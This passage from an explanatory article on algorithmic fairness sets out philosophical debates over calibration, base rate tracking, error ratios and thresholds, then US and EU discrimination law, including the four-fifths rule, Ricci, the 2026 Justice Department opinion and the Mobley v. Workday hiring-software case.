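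Hedden argues that when using an algorithm leads to injustice, the fault may lie in society or in the decision based on the prediction, rather than in the prediction itself. He draws an analogy with a city whose congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. He admits that algorithm designers usually have no power over taxes or bail laws, and that in some cases they should modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

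#### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva, who also thinks of fairness in terms of accuracy, argued in 2022 that even calibration is not necessary for fairness. The philosopher Lily Hu reproduces his example in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). In the example, an insurer scores drivers by their credit record alone, and the four groups below are equally large.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Risk score |
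|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young drivers with a score of 5% have a higher risk than old drivers with the same score, while young drivers with a score of 10% have a lower risk than old drivers with that score, so the scores are not calibrated by age. But these differences cancel out, so that young and old drivers have the same average risk (3.75%) and the same average score (7.5%). Eva concludes that the insurer is not unfair to either age group.

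He instead proposes base rate tracking, which requires any gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he considers this at least necessary for fairness. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. Adopting it would therefore not avoid the choice that the COMPAS dispute raised.

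Eva's criterion also forbids treating groups alike when their risks differ, but fairness sometimes seems to require treating them alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Frederick Schauer's example of airport security. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and most people would find it less fair to scan only the bags of riskier passengers.

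Hu objects that an old driver with good credit has the lowest risk of all but gets the same score as a riskier young driver. Old drivers with bad credit get a better deal than they deserve, but this cancelling out does not help the old driver with good credit. Hu also doubts that the insurer is fair to young drivers, since it sorts them by a credit record that has no bearing on their accidents.

#### Emily's score

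Hu mainly argues against the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once. She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people from every combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. One of them is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, whose chance of having the predicted outcome depends on how we classify her.

| Emily considered as | Share of that group, among people scoring 8, with the outcome |
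|---|---|
| A white person | 80% |
| A 20-year-old | 80% |
| A woman | 67.5% |
| A white 20-year-old woman | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age combined. It is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men with a score of 8 have the outcome. So there is no single answer to whether Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8. Probability theorists call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which class is the right one.

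Calibrating a predictor for more groups helps, but a predictor that makes any mistakes cannot be calibrated for every group. We can always define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, and it will not be calibrated for them. Hu adds that if we had a general method for finding each person's right reference class, we would not need calibration, because we could look up each person's probability directly.

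The argument succeeds against calibration as a guarantee to individuals, but calibration can still be useful as a diagnostic. If a score of 8 corresponds to a 92.5% chance for men and 67.5% for women, then some people with the same score have different risks, and the office using the score knows where to look. Hu says explicitly that she has not shown calibration to be worthless, and that people can go on using it as a diagnostic. But it loses its special status above the other metrics. Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar result in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

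### The equal-care view

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against the evidential view on the grounds that what a score means bears on what we should believe, while fairness usually concerns what we do. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies and still order the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find against him in a civil one on the same evidence, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

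A short calculation connects those costs to a decision. Suppose the tax office thinks that inspecting an honest filer is w times as bad as missing a faulty return. If a return has a probability r of being faulty, inspecting it has an expected cost of w × (1 − r) and leaving it alone has an expected cost of r. The office should therefore inspect when

r > w / (1 + w)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is about 91%. A tax office that inspected group A's returns above 50% and group B's only above 80% would be treating inspecting an honest filer as four times as bad in group B as in group A.

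Babic and Johnson King (2023) build a theory on this connection in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about the plight of people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes each group gets, and that unequal concern shows in unequal thresholds.

#### Error ratios

Hellman looks for signs of unequal concern by comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. At the error rates ProPublica reported for COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. On the face of it, someone had decided that detaining a harmless person was less serious if the person was Black than if the person was white.

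The tax tool's balance between wrong flags and misses is the same in both groups when measured in cases, but not when measured in rates. It makes 200 of each error in A and 80 of each in B. In rates, which Hellman uses, the ratio of wrong flags to misses is 1 in A (40% to 40%) and a quarter in B (10% to 40%). Blackstone's ratio, one of her main illustrations, compares numbers of people. COMPAS is unequal by either method, with 805 wrong flags to 532 misses for Black defendants and 349 to 461 for white defendants.

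Neither ratio reliably reveals a difference in concern, because each depends on who comes before the court as well as on how the court weighs mistakes. In Hellman's example, the police arrest the first 100 people they meet in the street. A court applying its usual standard of proof to them would produce a very different ratio of errors from the one it produces among people whom the police had good reason to arrest. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfair in themselves.

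In her view, they give an office reason to spend more on checking whether the data are biased, and to ask whether it is *compounding injustice*, which means using the effects of an earlier wrong to justify treating the victim worse now. Her example is a parole board that keeps people in prison because they suffered abuse as children, which raises their risk of reoffending. Even if the prediction is accurate, something about acting on it is troubling.

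#### Thresholds and their limits

In a paper subtitled *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, Robert Long (2020) rejects error rates altogether. He imagines the organizer of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall but knows only people's stride lengths. A man and a woman with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. The organizer excludes everyone above a certain stride length, wrongly turning away 40 of the 80 men and 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted. To equalize those rates with the same information, the organizer would have to exclude some women who were no more likely to be too tall than men who were allowed to go.

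Long argues that a fair procedure sets thresholds that give proper weight to the interests of the people it might misjudge. Those thresholds need calibrated scores, which the evidential view also requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks thresholds should differ between groups where a mistake harms one group more than another.

Long also states that, with calibrated scores and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is often true but not always, because a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on its average risk. If the eight coins in Hedden's room A that had a 12.5% chance of heads had a 25% chance instead, the room's base rate would rise to 55%, above room B's. Its false positive rate would be 33%, still below room B's 40%.

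Unlike error rates, thresholds do not shift when base rates change, which is an advantage in a measure of fairness. In practice, though, outsiders can often count errors but can seldom observe the threshold, especially when a judge weighs a score alongside other factors. Equal thresholds can also hide a lack of care at an earlier stage, such as data collection. A tax office that gathered detailed records on group B and almost none on group A could apply the same threshold to both groups' calibrated scores and still misjudge far more people in A.

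According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. Accuracy also shifts with base rates, which is why the tax tool is less accurate for group A although it catches the same share of faults in each group. The second condition matters because it keeps a gap that nobody could narrow from counting as unfair. Someone must still decide how much loss to the advantaged group is unreasonable.

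Lazar and Stone disagree with Hedden most about the role of history. They argue that background injustice can give us reasons to care about a gap in performance, even if the same gap would not matter in some other possible worlds. A gap between room A and room B need not worry them, but the same gap between Black and white borrowers may reinforce an injustice that helped to cause it. David Grant adds a reason that applies to individuals. Poor people who would repay a loan often lack the records to prove it because they live in neighbourhoods where many others default. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

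### Alike in which respects?

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, avoids choosing between groups' error rates by requiring similar treatment for similar people. Whether a decision counts as fair then depends entirely on the measure of how different two people are.

If the tax office measures difference by estimated risk of a faulty return, the requirement protects people only from being treated inconsistently with those estimates. Any bias in the estimates still affects who is inspected. If the office ignores risk and measures difference by income, a salaried employee and a market trader with the same income must have the same chance of inspection, even if traders' returns are faulty far more often. Both measures are coherent, and preferring one means taking a view on what taxpayers deserve.

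A lottery satisfies the requirement under any measure of similarity, because it gives everyone the same chance of inspection. A sharp cut-off usually violates it, because two people with risks of 49.9% and 50.1% are nearly alike but only one is inspected. To comply, the office would have to raise the chance of inspection gradually around the cut-off, and so choose some people at random.

Individual fairness may not be a separate idea from group fairness. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that it is closely related to his own group criterion, base rate tracking. Hellman thinks individual fairness captures the idea that officials should treat people rationally, but misses the concern that they should treat people as equals.

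#### Can race be separated from its correlates?

Deciding whether two people are alike is even harder when protected attributes are involved. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one because the white applicant earns more. If income is just a fact about each of them, the two were not alike. But if earning less is part of being Black in that society, the bank may have treated them differently because of race.

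In a dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs of people from two groups who are similar in everything except the protected attribute. This assumes that one can vary only race, for example, and hold everything else fixed, which Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny. Suppose an algorithm has no data on anyone's sex but learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, so that studying it is part of being male in that society, then in their view the algorithm has taken sex into account. Naftali Weinberger answers that researchers can still study discrimination causally by varying the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker receives, rather than race or sex itself.

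If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are entirely right, a metric that sorts people by a label in the data does not compare real social groups, and equal scores across those labels are weak evidence of fairness. A more cautious conclusion is that anyone who uses such a metric relies on a disputed theory of what race or sex is and should be ready to defend it.

Engineers meet the same problem when they decide which inputs to remove as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected attribute. On one account, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute. Attendance at a women's college might be a proxy if it predicts poor programming only through its association with sex. A postcode would not be, because it also reflects wealth, which affects whether people repay loans. On another account, whether an input is a proxy depends on why the correlation exists, so a postcode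 is a proxy for race wherever housing discrimination explains who lives there. An engineer would keep the postcode on the first account but have a reason to drop it on the second.

### Complaints that need no comparison

The views so far all compare one person or group with another. Joel Feinberg distinguished this comparative justice from a *non-comparative* kind, in which what a person is due does not depend on how anyone else fares. The distinction matters for debiasing because an office can achieve equality by treating everyone badly. If the tax office wrongly flagged more of group B's returns to match group A's rate, an honest filer in B would have a valid complaint even though people in A were treated just as badly.

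The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several complaints of this kind, including inaccuracy. Suppose a bank's records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, and the program learns to reject Jamilas. A reliable borrower named Jamila can object without knowing how the bank treats anyone else. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such an accident is not in itself a moral wrong, provided the name is not standing in for race. They think it becomes a moral concern if every lender uses the same program and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. Hellman also doubts that anyone has a right to the best available test. An exam that fails to separate excellent students from good ones disappoints the excellent students, but in her view it does not wrong one sex relative to the other.

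Some also object that the program judges people by statistics about others. Nearly all prediction does this, including a loan officer's, so banning the practice would rule out far more than algorithms. According to the encyclopedia, Benjamin Eidelson takes the more moderate position that a decision-maker may use generalizations about a group while also attending to how a person has exercised their autonomy. Schauer, by contrast, argues that equality sometimes requires us to ignore individual differences.

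People may also object that nobody can tell them why they were refused. Explanations can make decisions more accurate by exposing mistakes, but some philosophers think we owe them to people even when they don't. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to decide how to act knowing how others will judge you, and to correct their errors afterwards. Renée Jorgensen thinks the need is greatest in criminal law, because law must be public to be legitimate.

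Finally, some people think certain decisions must be made by a human. Linda Eggert argues that machines have no moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the capacity to appreciate what is morally at stake in an action. But Alex Albright found that when judges could override bail recommendations based on risk scores, they did so to impose cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This does not refute Eggert, because her point is about who should answer for a decision, not who makes fewer mistakes. But a court that leaves bail decisions to judges for her reasons may have to accept a larger racial gap.

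A confusion matrix cannot settle these complaints, although it is relevant to the one about accuracy. A tool could equalize every group metric in use and still be unexplained and unreliable, with no particular person in charge of it.

### Why no definition has won

Ten years after the COMPAS story, some philosophers defend calibration, base rate tracking or equal thresholds, Grant defends equalized odds, and others doubt that any statistic defines fairness. Three explanations of this disagreement differ on whether more argument would help.

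People may share one concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it. In John Rawls's account of justice, people can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. "Treat like cases alike" could be the shared concept of fairness. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view that algorithmic fairness is simply fairness applied to algorithms, not a special moral notion. If people do share one concept, rival definitions of fairness contradict each other, and a good counterexample can eliminate one of them.

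People who disagree about fairness may be using the word to answer different questions. Hellman says that comparing Northpointe's measure with ProPublica's is like comparing "apples to oranges", because one guides belief and the other guides action. Hu finds the same problem among philosophers. Eva writes about fairness to groups, Hedden about whether individuals are treated unfairly because of their group, and Long about fair procedures, yet they rebut one another as if they were all discussing the same thing. Kong (2025) observes that most research on fair machine learning assumes unfairness is wrong because it distributes goods unequally, and objects to focusing only on that idea.

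The confusion is worse between disciplines. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) describe lawyers, social scientists, humanities scholars and computer scientists who mean different things by "fairness" and, when challenged, fall back on their own discipline's idea of rigour. They argue that the COMPAS debate was bitter partly because people did not make clear how they were assessing fairness.

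Several of these positions are compatible because they answer different questions. A tax office could follow Hedden by calibrating its scores, follow Babic and Johnson King by applying one threshold, and follow Hellman by treating unequal error ratios as a reason to check its data. But some disputes remain even after the questions are distinguished. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its effect on a minority as a whole, including the victims of crime, who are often of the same race as the offender. Hellman would compare only the people whom the algorithm scores. She recognizes that these are different questions and argues that hers is the one that matters morally.

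The third explanation comes from W. B. Gallie, who proposed in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*. To call something democratic is to praise it for several features at once. People can reasonably rank those features differently, so arguing about the proper use of the word is part of using it. Fairness fits this description quite well. It includes accuracy, equal concern, respect for individuals and attention to past wrongs, and nobody has shown how to rank them. Hellman calls fairness a contested concept and expects good arguments for different conceptions of it.

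Mulligan and colleagues offer a shared set of dimensions that people can use to say which kind of fairness they mean, and decline to argue for a single "proper" conception. One of their aims is political, to show that a technical choice can decide a contested question of values.

Gallie's explanation is the hardest to test. It predicts that well-informed people who have clarified their terms will keep disagreeing, and so far they have. But they would also keep disagreeing about a difficult question that nobody had answered yet. The evidence is strongest for the claim that much of the dispute over COMPAS came from confusing different questions. The remaining disagreement is moral and of a familiar sort, and it is too early to call it permanent.

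Philosophers disagree about what fairness requires, but their arguments have weakened several of the proposed answers. Hedden notes that statistical parity is widely rejected as a requirement on predictions because even a perfect predictor violates it whenever base rates differ. Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's measure but concedes that unequal error ratios do not amount to unfairness. The claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for each individual looks very hard to defend after Hu's argument. Philosophers also agree about some cases. For example, none of these theories would support a court that convicted white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not.

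Because philosophers disagree, an engineer who equalizes the tax tool's false positive rates cannot justify the choice by citing the definition of fairness. The engineer needs a reason why equal inspection rates for honest filers matter more in this case than equally reliable flags. A colleague who has read the same philosophy and accepts the same figures may understand that reason and still reject it.

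## What the law counts as discrimination

American and European law both forbid discrimination, but neither specifies a fairness metric that every algorithm must satisfy. American law also restricts some of the methods engineers would use to satisfy one.

### Treatment and impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to do this on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended.

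The Supreme Court established the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the requirements shut out more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with performing the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Justice Department lawyers set out how a case now proceeds in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine:

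1. The people suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the people suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

Suppose an employer screened job applicants with a tool that had the same figures as the tax tool, except that a flag meant rejection and a "fault" meant poor job performance. The tool would accept 50% of group A and 80% of group B, and applicants could begin a case by showing that gap. The employer could reply that the tool does predict performance, because 60% of those it rejected in each group would have performed poorly, compared with 50% of all applicants in A and 20% in B. The applicants could then look for another tool that predicted performance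 as well but rejected fewer people in A. Under the legal test, selection rates are therefore considered first and accuracy second, and neither is enough to decide the case.

The tax office itself would face a different rule. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral government policy does not violate the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another. If A and B were races, the office's fourfold gap in false positive rates would be unconstitutional only if someone had intended it.

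The third step, the *less discriminatory alternative*, matters more for software than it did for diplomas, because engineers can often build many models that predict about equally well but select different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a legal duty to search for a model with a smaller gap before they put any model into use. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas respond in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that such a model is nearly always easy to find in hindsight on a fixed set of records, but that its smaller gap may not carry over to new applicants.

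It is also debatable how good the alternative has to be. The words "equally effective" come from court decisions, and the Office of Legal Counsel adds them in square brackets when it quotes the statute. If a second model is half a percentage point less accurate but halves the gap, someone who reads "equally effective" strictly will say that it doesn't count as an alternative.

### The four-fifths rule

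To decide whether a gap deserves attention, federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four of them adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The employer above would score 50/80, or 0.63.

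A ratio based on a few applicants may be due to chance, so analysts also test for statistical significance. One common test divides the gap in selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Three invented employers show how the ratio and the test can disagree.

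| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 70 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 900 (45%) | 0.90 | 3.17 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, though chance could easily explain its gap, while the third passes even though chance almost certainly does not explain its gap. Under the Guidelines, a large gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a small one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

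The rule is a guideline for scrutiny, not a definition of discrimination. An employer can win with a ratio below 0.8 by justifying the practice, and can lose with a ratio above it. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 96% of men and 84% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.88, which is above the threshold, but women are four times as likely to be rejected.

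In the theorems' terms, the four-fifths rule is a loose form of statistical parity, which does not account for who is qualified. This omission does little harm in a lawsuit, where qualifications come up at the next step. It matters more when engineers make the ratio a design target, as some vendors of hiring tests, including pymetrics, have done.

### When the remedy may be discrimination

The simplest way to close a gap between groups after training a model is to give each group its own cut-off score. In American hiring this is usually illegal. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to forbid employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An engineer who equalized false positive rates this way would be treating applicants differently because of their group.

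Leaving the attribute out of the model avoids that problem but may leave the disparate impact in place, because proxies such as postcode remain. Calibration can raise the same problem as separate cut-offs, since it may require scores that depend on the group, as it did for the tax tool's unflagged returns. An employer that corrected applicants' test scores in this way would have to explain why the correction did not count as adjusting them by race.

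Most other debiasing methods fall between these two. An engineer may use race during training to measure the gap and penalize it, but not include race among the finished model's inputs. Lawyers disagree about whether this is disparate treatment, and much of the disagreement is about how to read *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

In Ricci v. DeStefano, the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. It said an employer could throw out results for that reason only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that the city lacked one.

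On a permissive reading of *Ricci*, the timing mattered, because the city acted after named people had taken the exam and earned their places. The Court also said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Choosing among models before anyone has applied looks more like designing an exam than discarding its results. Hellman goes further, arguing that an algorithm can sometimes use race itself to determine which other facts about a person are informative without this being disparate treatment.

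The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and that the victims are the people it disadvantages. On this view, an engineer who picks the second of two equally accurate models *because* it selects more Black applicants would be discriminating intentionally, even though neither model uses race. This reading is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, which penalizes an employer for refusing to make that kind of swap. The Office regards this tension as a reason to narrow disparate-impact law.

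### Federal retreat and local rules

In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". His Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. It also directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

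In the order, Trump describes the doctrine as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That describes the three steps poorly, because an employer can justify a gap and win. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains the provisions added in 1991.

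The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, supplied the legal argument on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had been reading the law unconstitutionally, because holding employers liable for effects alone pushes them towards racial quotas. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory, and it would change each step of a case:

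- People suing must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and must allege specific facts to that effect from the start.
- The employer need show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
- Any alternative must work just as well, with cost taken into account. If its effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

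A résumé-screening algorithm would probably benefit from this presumption, though the Office does not discuss algorithms. The Office also rejects the Uniform Guidelines' requirement that employers validate tests with an adverse impact, and counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each type of validation study.

Supreme Court decisions give the Office some support. In 2015 the Court warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas, and in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it limited a similar rule in voting law to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intent. But in *Griggs* the Court ruled against Duke Power, which the lower courts had cleared of discriminatory intent. The Office replies that those findings were doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The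 1991 text is a bigger obstacle. It requires employers to *demonstrate* that a practice is job-related, and presuming that it is would relieve them of much of that burden. The National Women's Law Center (NWLC 2026) objects that the Office's opinion disregards more than fifty years of settled law and Congress's intent.

The opinion is not a court ruling, and lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, while *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) says it binds every federal agency. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as can people relying on state law, according to *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026). Employers are therefore unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, as *DOJ Unintentional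 Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported. They may hesitate to fix a gap that testing reveals, but without testing they may not learn of it until they are sued.

Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Under California's rules, a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and how well. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

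New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, relies on disclosure. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

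The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The median may also be far from the cut-off the employer uses. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a large gap between groups at that cut-off and a small one at the median, just as COMPAS's racial gap changed with the cut-off. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills notes that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticized the city's enforcement.

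### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case on hiring algorithms began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. The plaintiffs say some rejections arrived within hours, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

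Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements, and that they are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That is a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact, which concerns how a tool's results affect each group, even if the tool ignores these attributes.

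In *Mobley v. Workday*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin's rulings have so far concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an "employment agency", but accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of employers that let its software advance or reject candidates (Akin Gump, 2026). She also provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim about age (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). At that stage she had to decide only whether their allegations were plausible and similar enough to hear together.

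In 2026 the plaintiffs won several procedural disputes and lost others. On 6 March Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. On 22 June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court then refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

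| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed |
| Is Workday liable as the employers' agent? | Plausible enough to proceed; not proven |
| Can job applicants sue over disparate impact by age? | Yes, on Lin's reading of the law |
| Do the tools disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Alleged and denied; no finding |
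| Can the applicants sue as a group? | Age claim provisionally yes; hearing on 9 March 2027 |

The fourth question is the one a fairness metric could help answer, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its own bias tests as privileged because its lawyers had curated the data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. In filings of 10 November, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, since the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it. It also argued that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the filings, stresses that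 these are Workday's arguments, not findings.

Even with better data, the impact ratio would depend on what counts as being denied a recommendation. One disputed feature rates an applicant's match to a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left open whether anything below "strong" counts as a denial. The system is also so large that even a very small gap can be statistically significant. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to testimony that the plaintiffs cite. If a million older applicants had an offer rate of 7.5% and a million younger ones 7.6%, the gap would be statistically significant (z = 2.7), although the impact ratio would be 0.99.

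The federal retreat has a limited effect on Mobley's case because the suit is private and his age claim rests on a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address.

### Proportionality in Europe

EU law draws a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, and it is lawful only under narrow exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Judges apply this test of *proportionality* to the facts of each case.

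Accurate statistics do not excuse direct discrimination. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because the two groups' risks differ, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the exemption that had let them do so. An insurer's scores could therefore be illegal even if using sex made them perfectly calibrated.

European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985 about 77% of men and 69% of women qualified, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that the gap was large enough, but said that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted, and left the decision to the British judges. They found the gap sufficient but the rule justified.

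*CHEZ* (2015) shows how much a finding of discrimination depends on context. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six metres or more above the ground in a mostly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had theirs at eye level. The company said it was preventing tampering. Everyone in the district had the high meters, whether Roma or not, and the woman who complained was not Roma. The Court of Justice told the national court to examine the company's reasons, whether a less restrictive method would have worked, and how offensive and stigmatizing the practice was, which a confusion matrix cannot show.

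In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue that no fixed metric can replace judges' case-by-case judgment. They reviewed European case law and found no settled rule on how large a disparity must be, whom to compare with whom, or when statistics are needed. Judges often decide these points by intuition. They regard much of this flexibility as a strength because it lets the law adapt to new situations, but it leaves programmers without a rule to encode. They also warn that intuition works less well on algorithms. For example, a woman who would notice that her employer promotes only men cannot see which job advertisements a program never showed her.

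One proposal would give judges a common statistic to start from, *conditional demographic disparity*. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted, both overall and within categories that a court considers legitimate, such as the kind of job applied for.

| | Men accepted | Men rejected | Women accepted | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
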